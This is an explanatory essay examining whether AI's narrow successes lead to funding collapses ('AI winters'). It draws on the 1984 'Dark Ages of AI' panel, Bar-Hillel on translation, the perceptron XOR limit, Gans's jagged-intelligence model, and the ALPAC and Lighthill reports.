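# Must narrow AI progress generalise before the funding collapses? The inference from specialised success to an AI winter

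## What does the argument from narrow success to an AI winter claim?

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes several cycles since the 1950s in which governments and companies invested heavily in artificial intelligence (AI) after an apparent breakthrough, then withdrew their money when the results disappointed them. Researchers call the periods of reduced funding "AI winters". The argument from narrow success is meant to explain these winters and to predict future ones. It claims that AI programs tend to get very good at one task without the skill spreading to others, so progress runs out and funders who wanted something more like a mind stop paying.

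### Narrow systems, general ability, benchmarks and transfer

A narrow system is an AI system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, gives the self-driving car as an example. Such a car can drive a passenger across a city but can't help with a tax return.

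General ability is competence across many kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared the system for. For example, a good office assistant may calm an angry customer, rebook a flight and work out why the new printer jams, all in one morning. The nearest thing in AI is the general-purpose model, a single trained model that people use for many tasks, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots.

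General ability is a matter of degree, and people draw the line in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose. The argument for including it is that researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. A stricter reader would call it narrow because all of those tasks concern molecules. The report also describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", because the same system can do well on a difficult test and fail at something basic. A model can therefore attempt many kinds of task but do only some of them well, which makes the claim that AI's successes are narrow harder to check than it sounds.

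A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A high score is an imperfect guide to how a system will perform in practice, just as a high exam mark is an imperfect guide to how a candidate will do in a job. Mitchell's example is reading. Programs outscored human test-takers on collections such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and headlines then announced that computers were getting better at reading than people. The collections tested only a very limited version of reading, and some let a program score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.

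Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on another, as when someone who knows Spanish learns Italian faster. The argument for an AI winter has little force if AI systems show a lot of transfer, because success on one task then brings progress on others. Without transfer, researchers have to solve every task separately.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" goes back to the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the conference was starting to feel like a trade show and that anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job. Startups were selling expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. During this boom, Drew McDermott of Yale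 chaired a panel at the meeting called "The Dark Ages of AI".

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript in which Drew McDermott reports a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, and then sketches a worst case. In this scenario, five years on, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". Japan's rival project, the Fifth Generation, gets nowhere, and the Japanese government leaves computing. Every startup fails, and Texas Instruments and the other big companies lose interest. The backlash is so strong that nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurry to rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after "nuclear winter", the global cooling that some scientists expected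 from the soot of a nuclear war.

Later accounts get the term's origin slightly wrong. The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (Umbrello, 2021) credits it to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, but Minsky was not on the panel. The speakers were Drew McDermott, Schank, the journalist Mitch Waldrop, Ron Ohlander of the military research agency DARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State, and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, whose surname has added to the confusion. Schank was gloomy, but he used the phrase "dark ages". Drew McDermott did not claim to have coined the term either, and attributed it to unnamed others.

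Accounts of Drew McDermott's worst case tend to omit two further details. He did not think it likely, "nor even a milder version of it", and he described a particular programme collapsing first, with the general loss of money coming at the end of a chain of events. Mitchell's quotation replaces the name of the Strategic Computing Initiative with "[funding]", which removes that chain. The difference between losing one programme and losing funding generally matters because whether the first leads to the second is one of the main points in dispute.

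### Three meanings of "winter"

In a conversation among seven experts recorded by AIhub (2020), a news site for AI research, Oskar von Stryk said that "AI winter" could mean that overheated expectations cool down, funding goes down, or progress is lacking. Steve Hanson answered that people usually mean that funding "dries up in all directions".

Progress, expectations and funding don't always fall together. At the 1984 panel, Schank said that an official at the American military research agency had complained of having more research money than researchers to spend it on. He also said that a former student, Robert Wilensky, thought doomsday had already arrived because the conference had no content. If both were right, AI then had plenty of money and little progress. Expectations can also cool while spending continues. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reported in mid-November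 that over six months shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had lost 29% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. These losses may foreshadow a fall in funding, but the AI field can still buy chips and pay researchers after a bad half-year on the stock market.

From here on, "AI winter" means a loss of funding together with a loss of interest in AI research. Funding must fall by about half or more in real terms, across the whole field, and for years. This definition is deliberately strict, because a looser one would include the "AI dusk" that Chandrasekaran told the 1984 audience to expect, in which the bubble shrinks without bursting.

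### The argument in four premises

1. AI's successes are narrow. Systems do well at particular tasks, and success at one brings little ability at others.
2. Narrow progress stalls without general advances. Researchers use up the tasks that suit their methods, and the tasks that remain call for general ability.
3. Funders paid in expectation of general ability. They took the narrow successes as signs that it was coming.
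4. When that expectation fails, money leaves the whole field, including the parts of it that work.

It follows that AI must become more general or face a winter.

This argument is a reconstruction. No single author gives it in this form, and the people who supply its parts would not all accept the whole. Mitchell comes closest. She writes that the field "continually advances in relatively narrow areas", that people mistake these advances for first steps toward general intelligence (the "first-step fallacy"), and that enthusiasm and funding dried up in the past when progress stalled. But she attributes this cycle to overconfident prediction, so a field that built and promised only narrow systems would presumably be fairly safe from it.

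Mukunda (2026) gives a current version of premises 1 and 2 in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He grants AI's successes, beginning with OpenAI's solution in 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. But he argues that these successes come in fields such as coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which have large stores of data, quick feedback, and answers that are clearly right or wrong. People apply intelligence to such problems first, which leaves the problems where it is less useful, so he concludes that AI's power is unlikely to keep growing. This supports the stall in premise 2, though for a somewhat different reason. A cancer experiment on living tissue takes years however clever the experimenter is. If slow feedback is the obstacle, a more general AI would face it too.

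Premise 3 is the premise people argue for least. *A brief history of AI* (2021) traces the first winter to researchers who saw good early results on simple examples and made overconfident predictions, after which governments cut their funding. This is stronger evidence of what researchers promised than of what funders expected to get. Accounts differ on what funders expected from the Strategic Computing Initiative. Mitchell describes it as funding for progress into general AI, while Haigh says its backers sold it to Congress on promises of direct military uses. A funder who orders a self-driving vehicle and does not get one has a reason to stop paying that has nothing to do with general intelligence.

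Gary Marcus states premise 4 clearly in *Deep Learning* (2018), where he warned that if driverless cars disappointed, "the whole field of AI" could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. Accounts differ on how the disappointment would spread. Umbrello reports that the historian Daniel Crevier compared it to falling dominoes, with cynicism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders. Schank thought the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about large companies that had set up AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He feared that these groups would disappoint the companies, whose presidents would then complain about AI to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

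### "Must" or "tends to", and by when?

The conclusion above contains the word "must", but most people who worry about a winter do not go that far. Mitchell, for example, calls the continuation of the cycle "likely". One good counterexample would refute the "must" claim, such as a narrow method that kept improving for decades with no general advance behind it, or a famous disappointment after which total funding held up. A claim about a tendency can survive counterexamples, but it needs a decent number of supporting cases, and the usual histories offer two big winters. Haigh argues that the 1970s winter did not happen at all, because the research community grew steadily through the decade, which would leave only one case to generalise from.

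A tendency also weakens as it passes through four steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each premise has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. All four then hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Someone can find every step quite plausible and still think the conclusion more likely false than true. (A winter could of course arrive by some other route, such as a general budget cut, so 0.41 would not be the whole chance of one.)

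A second ambiguity is whether the argument makes a claim about history or about timing. The historical claim is that past winters happened because narrow successes ran out and funders who had hoped for more gave up. The timing claim is that there is a winter if G comes after M, where G is the date when AI becomes general enough to repay what funders expected of it, and M is the date when their patience or capital runs out. Steady progress can still be too slow to prevent this, so the timing claim does not need premise 2.

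Marcus now argues similarly that even if the systems are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions going into them. He also admits that high valuations lasted far longer than he expected when he began issuing warnings in August 2023. In the AIhub conversation, Tom Dietterich described a similar worry within a single company. A colleague in industry had managers who had seen deep learning succeed quickly in speech recognition, where the engineers had 20 years of experience to build on. The managers then wanted the same in fields like self-driving cars, where the company had no such experience, and the colleague doubted that corporate funding cycles would last long enough.

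Either claim could be false while the other is true. Even if government agencies in the 1980s behaved just as the historical claim says, we still wouldn't know how long today's companies and investors are willing to wait. The timing claim also needs a date, or at least a range, before anyone can test it, because otherwise continued funding is always consistent with a later collapse. Drew McDermott's worst case specified five years.

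### The main reply

The usual answer is that specialised methods are real progress. A program that reads scans or routes deliveries is useful even if it never leads to anything more general, people will pay for it, and engineers can keep improving it. Those who give this answer accept premise 1 but deny premise 2. They also deny premise 3 when a scan-reader is what the customer wanted. Others reject premise 1 because they think general-purpose models have already made AI's successes broad.

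John McDermott, who had built one of the best-known expert systems, disputed premise 4 at the 1984 panel. He described four false hopes a customer might have, about which tasks AI could do, how little training its builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and whether a working system would ever make mistakes. In each case he expected the disappointed customer to become better informed and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. An audience member objected that the companies with big money did have high expectations, and that nobody should dismiss this. In 2020 Michael Littman gave AIhub a more cautious version of McDermott's view, saying he thought the large-scale use of AI protects against the worst kind of winter.

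This works only if funders credit the useful systems to AI, and AI researchers have not always helped them do so. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) cites the computer scientist James Hendler's view that expert systems succeeded in industry but AI researchers "disowned" them in favour of topics on which they had made less progress. Schank did something similar on the panel, where he was happy for companies to sell such products so long as they called them "derivatives" and did not confuse them with AI.

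## Why might success in narrow tasks run out?

One of the earliest arguments that success in a narrow task can run out concerns translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) told a children's story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

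"Pen" can mean something to write with or an enclosure where small children play. Readers pick the playpen without noticing the choice, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are. A translator has to choose if the target language has a separate word for each, and neither grammar nor a dictionary settles it. A programmer could add a rule that "in the pen" means the playpen, but then "the ink was in the pen" would be mistranslated. Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, but dismissed the idea because he thought people know, in some sense, infinitely many facts.

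In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the longer survey to which the story is an appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that researchers had quickly solved many problems, which made a finished system look close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that were left were much harder. This is premise 2 in its plainest form. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and reported a growing minority view that the field was at an impasse it would not leave "without a radical change in the whole approach". On this view, machines working alone would never approach a qualified human translator, even on scientific texts. He had no such objection to machines working with people, and in 1960 he expected high-quality commercial translation, done partly by machine, in the near future.

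I think his diagnosis has held up better than his prediction.

In 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines, and today's language models easily interpret the example of John's toy box. But these models were trained on enormous amounts of text about boxes, pens and nearly everything else, which is close to the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel dismissed. A defender of premise 2 can say that translation stalled until methods became broader, though a critic can answer that much of the improvement came from systems that only translated.

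### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell also credits Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it for the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Mitchell's examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. Each had been described as a step towards something much larger.

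Naming part of a program after a human ability can make it easier to overestimate what the program does. Mitchell quotes Drew McDermott, who later chaired the "Dark Ages" panel, complaining in 1976 about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything.

Trees are only so tall, and getting better at climbing them does not turn into rocketry. Only the height limit would make the monkey's progress stall. A monkey could go on climbing taller trees for years, and collect a lot of fruit, without getting anywhere near the moon. So the first-step fallacy bears more on premise 3, about what funders expected, than on premise 2. Someone who assumes a continuum without evidence has made a mistake, but there may still be a continuum. GPT-3 is an awkward example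 of the fallacy because later models in the same line are general-purpose, though nobody could have established in 2020 that they would be just by looking at what GPT-3 did well.

The argument from the fallacy to a stall needs a claim about what stands in the way. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense. Mitchell, drawing on Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, argues that people keep failing to expect it because they are least aware of what their minds do best. Walking down a crowded pavement feels easier than playing chess, so researchers who solve chess think they have dealt with the difficult part. If this is right, the tasks that remain at any time are harder than they look.

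### Common sense and brittleness

Companies were just starting to buy expert systems when John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", published *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983). He observed that hardly any of these programs had common sense, meaning the facts and reasoning abilities that every adult has, and that "many applications will require it".

His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and finally recommended a course of antibiotics. If a doctor told it that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long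 before the two weeks were up, because cholera kills through diarrhoea, which must be treated first.

This sharp failure on cases slightly outside those a system was built for is called brittleness. McCarthy attributed it to how such programs store facts. For example, a person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise, or explain why there wasn't one. An if-then rule contains the fact only as part of one procedure, so a programmer has to think of any other use and write it in. Corrections are laborious for the same reason. A person can learn from one sentence that only pregnant women have amniotic fluid, but to give MYCIN that fact, a programmer had to read part of the program, change some of its rules and add another.

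McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. A doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. His title also refers only to "some" expert systems. His argument implies that programs without common sense can be useful where a competent person supplies what is missing, but that there are other jobs they cannot do alone. How soon progress reaches that limit depends on how many jobs of the first kind there are, which McCarthy did not estimate.

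### Skill from data

Modern systems mostly learn from examples, so nobody has to foresee every use of a fact. This removes McCarthy's particular difficulty, but the systems are brittle in another way. Mitchell attributes this partly to shortcut learning, in which a system gets correct answers from statistical quirks in its training data, as some programs did on the reading tests.

Marcus collected several cases in *Deep Learning*. In one, researchers tested sixteen models that answered questions by highlighting words in a passage. When they added a misleading sentence to each passage, such as an invented one about a quarterback in a different bowl game, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In another, a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen, which suggests that it had not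 learned what a paddle is.

His explanation goes back to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small neural networks to copy a number, so that an input of 12 should give an output of 12. The networks received each number in binary, with one input for the ones, one for the twos, one for the fours and so on. He trained them only on even numbers. They copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. Adding units or layers did not help.

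In binary every even number ends in 0, so during training the ones input and the correct ones output were always off. The training procedure changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the connections from the ones input, which carried no signal, never changed. The network also learned to keep the ones output off whatever the other inputs were. As a result, it turned 1111 (15) into 1110 (14). Marcus concluded that such networks can interpolate, or fill in cases that lie among their training examples, but cannot extrapolate to cases outside them. Two decades later, he thought that deep learning still had this problem and might well be approaching a wall.

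A defender of the networks can fairly reply that nothing in the training data favoured "copy the number" over "copy the number but end it in 0", since the two rules agree on every even number. People prefer the first rule because they have expectations about what sort of rule somebody is likely to have in mind. Including some odd numbers in the training data would also have prevented this particular failure. Marcus accepted that wider training data can help, though he thought this worked better for images than for language.

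Since 2018 developers have broadened the training data, especially for language, on a scale that few people expected then. Marcus listed questions that he thought nobody had tried to tackle with deep learning, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots built on deep learning now answer them easily. He could still argue that the training data has grown to cover these questions and that deep learning still fails outside its data. That may be true, but such a limit does little to block progress when developers can extend it by paying for more data.

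In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of skill at a given task. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new, just as an exam mark may not distinguish a student who understood the textbook from one who memorised past papers.

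Chollet's argument about skill partly undercuts the view that narrow success runs out, though people often cite him in support of it. If developers can buy skill, narrow progress can continue for as long as they can pay. Marcus similarly said that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any technique besides deep learning. How long narrow progress can continue then depends on how much each further gain in skill costs.

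For some problems the cost is frightening. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, use a theorem from 1982 about learning an unknown smooth function from examples. In the worst case, the number of examples grows roughly as

(1/ε)^((2s + d)/s),

where ε is the typical error one will accept, d is the number of inputs, and s measures how smooth the function is. Take s = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignore constant factors. With 10 inputs the exponent is 7, so the learner needs about ten million examples. With 100 inputs the exponent is 52, and nobody will ever collect 10⁵² examples of anything.

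Yet the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 learned to sort pictures into about a thousand categories from roughly a million examples, although each picture contained many thousands of pixel values. The theorem covers the worst function in a very large class, and sorting pictures is far from the worst case. A cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the frame, for instance, and the network's designers built this kind of regularity into its connections. So some tasks need far fewer examples than the formula suggests, but it's hard to tell in advance which ones.

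### A limit with a proof

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a famous example of a method that reached a provable limit, and the proof takes only a few lines. It is about the simplest possible neural network. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b. A theorem from 1962 guarantees that if some setting of these numbers classifies every training example correctly, the standard training procedure will find such a setting after a limited number of mistakes.

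Now ask it to compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. (A stair light with a switch on each floor works like this.) The perceptron would have to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

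Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the top and bottom ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such numbers exist. A perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right, and more data or longer training will not change that. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described this kind of limit in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

But adding a second layer solves the problem. Unit A outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, which happens when at least one input is 1. Unit B outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A final unit takes A and B as inputs and outputs 1 when A − B − 0.5 > 0.

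| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each of the three units is itself a perceptron, so the proof set a limit only on single-layer networks, not on neural networks in general, let alone on AI. Getting past that limit took another layer, which is a modest piece of engineering, and didn't require general ability. This is a problem for premise 2 as stated, because even where a narrow method provably stalls, progress may restart without a general advance.

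Even when suitable connection weights for a network exist, they can be hard to find. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that deciding whether even a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The practical answer was backpropagation, which works out how each connection contributes to the error. The paper that made it popular came out in 1986, seventeen years after *Perceptrons*. A research field can survive a delay of that length, but few funders will wait that long. A limit on one method can therefore hold up a whole line of work until people find a replacement, which supports the sceptic's claim about timing more than the claim that narrow progress must stop.

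### The "winter regime"

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar try to turn such cases into a general account of winters. They sort the obstacles to a method into three constraints:

- A representational constraint means that the method cannot express the right answer at all, as with the perceptron and XOR.
- A computational constraint means that finding the answer takes too long. A chess program that examined every line of play would face about 35⁸⁰ positions, or 10¹²³.
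- A statistical constraint means that guarantees of good performance on new cases need an unrealistic amount of data. By their rough estimate, a network with 10,000 connections would have needed about 32 million labelled examples for a guarantee to within five percentage points, far more than anyone had in the 1980s.

A method is in a "winter regime" when at least two of the three constraints limit it at once, given realistic amounts of data and computing power.

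The paper is a useful catalogue, particularly because it lists what later eased each obstacle. Deep networks, for example, used to have vanishing gradients. The training signal passes backwards through the layers, and if each layer halves it, only about a millionth is left after twenty layers. As with XOR, researchers used fixes specific to the method, in this case different activation functions, more careful starting values and connections that skip layers.

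It is weaker as a theory of winters. Its central proposition is that if two of the constraints bind, the method suffers from at least one of three problems: unavoidable error, infeasible training, or empty guarantees. But each of these problems is more or less a restatement of one constraint, so a single binding constraint would be enough to produce one of them, and the proposition doesn't need to require two. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar say that the proposition reorganises known results and proves no new limit.

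It is also unclear when a constraint "binds". Training a neural network is still intractable in the worst case, and the classical guarantees are still mostly vacuous for very large networks. Read literally, then, the definition puts today's deep learning in a winter regime during an enormous boom. The paper replies that these constraints no longer limit deep learning in practice. That is reasonable, but it means we find out whether a method is in the winter regime by seeing whether it works, so the label has no predictive value. The paper calls this kind of fragility necessary but not sufficient for a method's collapse, and it leaves out economics and institutions. Even if it is right, a method's fragility need not cause a loss of funding across the field, since researchers can move to another method and take their funding with them.

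### Why users may see less progress than benchmarks show

Narrow progress might also continue while users see much less of it than the scores suggest. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains this with a simple mathematical model. He places all possible tasks along a line and scatters points on it where the AI has the correct answer. The AI has to interpolate between these points, so its error is small near a point and largest in the middle of a gap.

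Suppose there are just two gaps, one of length 1 and one of length 9. A benchmark that tests each gap once finds an average length of 5. But a user whose tasks fall anywhere along the line with equal probability lands in the long gap nine times out of ten. The average gap that this user meets is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers tend to find buses more crowded than the bus company's average, since most passengers are on the crowded ones. The average length a user experiences is the mean of the squared lengths divided by the mean length, which for gaps of 1 and 9 is 41/5, or 8.2. Gans uses the example of bridge spans of 2 and 8 metres, which also average 5 metres, although a walker experiences an average of 6.8. In his model, the average squared error within a gap is one sixth of its length, so with gaps of 1 and 9 the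 user's average squared error is 64% higher than the benchmark implies.

Making the AI better everywhere does not remove the discrepancy. If developers double the density of points, the gaps shrink to 0.5 and 4.5. The benchmark average halves to 2.5 and the user's halves to 4.1, which is still 64% higher. But the location of new points matters a great deal. Adding one point in the middle of the original long gap leaves gaps of 1, 4.5 and 4.5, and the user's average falls from 8.2 to 4.15. Adding it in the middle of the short gap instead leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 9, and the user's average only falls to 8.15. The benchmark average is 3.3 in both cases, so a company that wants a better score has no reason to prefer the more useful improvement.

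Gans concludes that managers who buy AI because of its benchmark results will sometimes adopt systems that make their workers worse off on average, which is likely to lead to disappointment. He also concludes that users who have learned to avoid certain tasks may never discover that the AI has become good at them, so real progress can look like a stall. However, users who can tell where the AI's gaps are can avoid them and benefit from a system that would probably do them more harm than good if they relied on it blindly. McCarthy's doctor, who knew what MYCIN left out, was a user of this kind.

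All of this depends on the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Gans derives the effect from a model and does not measure it. In practice, common requests probably also have the most training data, so users may spend most of their time where the points are dense. A benchmark full of rare and difficult questions could then make a system look worse than it feels to use. Gans recommends weighting benchmark results by records of actual use, which would show whether a benchmark makes a system look better or worse than a particular group of users finds it.

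Progress doesn't stall in the model. Each added point reduces the error or leaves it unchanged at every task on the line, and the average error keeps falling as the points get denser. The model instead supports the suspicion that funders could lose patience while progress continues.

### From "no guarantee" to "must stop"

Bar-Hillel, McCarthy, Marcus and Chollet give good reasons to think that success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. A funder who sees a program beat a chess champion or pass a reading test learns little about whether it can run an office. Researchers also plausibly tend to solve the easier tasks first. If they do, forecasts that extend the early rate of success will usually be too optimistic.

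To conclude that narrow progress must stop, one would also have to show that specialised methods have nearly run out of tasks they can do, and that nobody will find another specialised method that adds more. The perceptron proof shows neither, because adding a second layer removed the limitation it identified. Bar-Hillel came closest to asserting both, but he did so about translation, which machines can now do.

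## Did narrow results cause the funding cuts of 1966 to 1974?

In 1964, four years after Bar-Hillel published his toy box story, the American government asked seven scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whether machine translation was worth paying for. John R. Pierce of Bell Labs chaired the committee. Thomas Haigh lists its sponsors as the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). These agencies wanted to read foreign documents, especially Russian science.

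The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was less accurate than human translation, and also slower and about twice as expensive, partly because people had to correct the output. It also found no shortage of human translators. It recommended that the government support basic research in computational linguistics and give translators practical help, such as better glossaries and partly automated tools. It also suggested checking whether anybody read the translations. Haigh reports that American funding for machine translation then dried up.

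This severe cut fits the argument from narrow success badly. The argument concerns systems that master a narrow task but fail to generalise, whereas machine translation failed at the task its sponsors were paying for. An agency that wants Russian papers in English can stop paying for bad translations without holding any view about general intelligence. A defender of the argument can reply that the machines translated badly because they lacked general knowledge, as Bar-Hillel said. That supports premise 2, that narrow progress stalls without general advances, but not premise 3, that funders had paid in expectation of general ability.

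Funders also withdrew money from only one line of work. During the 1960s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously, and reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

### Lighthill's three categories

The other famous report of the period is British. In September 1971 Brian Flowers, chair of the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of science in British universities, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill. The catalogue entry *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, from the Centre for Scientific Archives, quotes the letter, in which Flowers asked for an appreciation of AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs". Lighthill was an expert on fluids and an outsider to AI. He later charged for 39 days' work.

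He finished the survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), in July of the following year. The SRC published it in 1973 with four replies, a collection now usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He sorted AI research into three categories:

- A, for advanced automation, covered machines that replace people at specific jobs, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical.
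- C, for computer-based studies of the central nervous system, covered models that psychologists and biologists could compare with data on people and animals.
- B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered programs that imitate human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks, without doing a useful job.

Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. But he compared the work in A with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same years. For example, a British firm had used conventional control methods to build an automatic landing system for airliners, and regulators had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. He found that the AI programs that did well were those whose designers had put in a lot of detailed knowledge of one subject. His best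 example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

He was much harsher about B. He found the evidence "to some extent encouraging" about highly specialised programs but "wholly discouraging" about general-purpose ones. He expected that over the next 25 years A would merge with engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and B would lose prestige and eventually funding.

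According to the argument from narrow success, funders will abandon AI if it stays narrow. Lighthill's advice was almost the opposite. He was happy for the SRC to pay for narrow work, provided the researchers stayed close to a real problem, but he doubted the value of research that aimed at generality. If funders had followed his advice exactly, specialised work would have kept its funding, contrary to premise 4.

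### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave one general cause for the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has n choices at each step and must plan r steps ahead, there are nʳ possible plans.

Suppose a robot arm can make ten different moves with the blocks on a table at each step, and its computer can check a million plans a second. The computer can check all 10⁵, or 100,000, five-step plans in a tenth of a second. Checking all 10¹⁰ ten-step plans takes nearly three hours, and checking all 10¹⁵ fifteen-step plans takes about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster lets the robot plan only three more steps in the same time. This is why Lighthill thought faster machines would not make general methods practical.

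Now suppose a programmer adds rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as "clear the top of a block before you lift it", that leave only two sensible moves at each step. The number of fifteen-step plans falls to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and the computer checks them all in about a thirtieth of a second. But a rule about lifting blocks does not help a program play chess or analyse chemicals, so somebody has to think of new rules for each subject. Lighthill inferred that the intelligence in these programs came from their programmers. The best chess programs of 1972 played about as well as a decent county club player in England, and he credited this mainly to the people who had supplied the programs' methods for judging a position.

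The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out blind search. Someone might still find heuristics that work across many subjects, or write a program that learns its own. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made roughly this reply in Lighthill and colleagues. He agreed that nobody yet knew how to make a program develop its own heuristics, but said that no one could know how far the method would go, and that Lighthill's pessimism seemed "almost an act of faith". The proof about perceptrons also set a limit on only one method.

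McCarthy complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery, when researchers had known about it from the beginning. He conceded that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

Lighthill's forecast was fairly accurate. He reported that most people who had studied the work did not expect highly general systems with large stores of knowledge in the 20th century, and no such systems arrived. He was less reliable about narrow tasks. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but machines were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques before the century ended.

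### What was the middle category for?

Most of the published disagreement was about whether category B had a purpose of its own. Sutherland said it did, and that the letter should stand for "basic" research into the mechanisms that make intelligent behaviour possible. Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and it would be odd to describe "building wind tunnels" as the link between aircraft design and the study of bird flight. Michie thought robots tested theories of intelligence in the same way, though he admitted that these theories were at a primitive stage.

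McCarthy thought the three categories left out AI's main scientific aim, which was to study information and problem solving whether the solver was an animal, a person or a machine. He also thought the comparison with automatic landing was unfair. Conventional engineering had succeeded by making the problem narrow, since an airliner's landing system gets its exact position from radio signals and lands on a straight, cleared runway. AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it and that the machine would have to tell apart from a road.

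Sutherland and Michie also pointed to useful by-products, especially programming languages. Lighthill had already accepted much of this. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, thought AI researchers were claiming credit for ideas that others had used for years. He called machine translation a technological failure but said it had taught people a good deal about language, and that AI had borrowed from it. He wanted funders neither to reject AI nor to give it special access to money, because the name covered activities too varied for a single policy to make sense.

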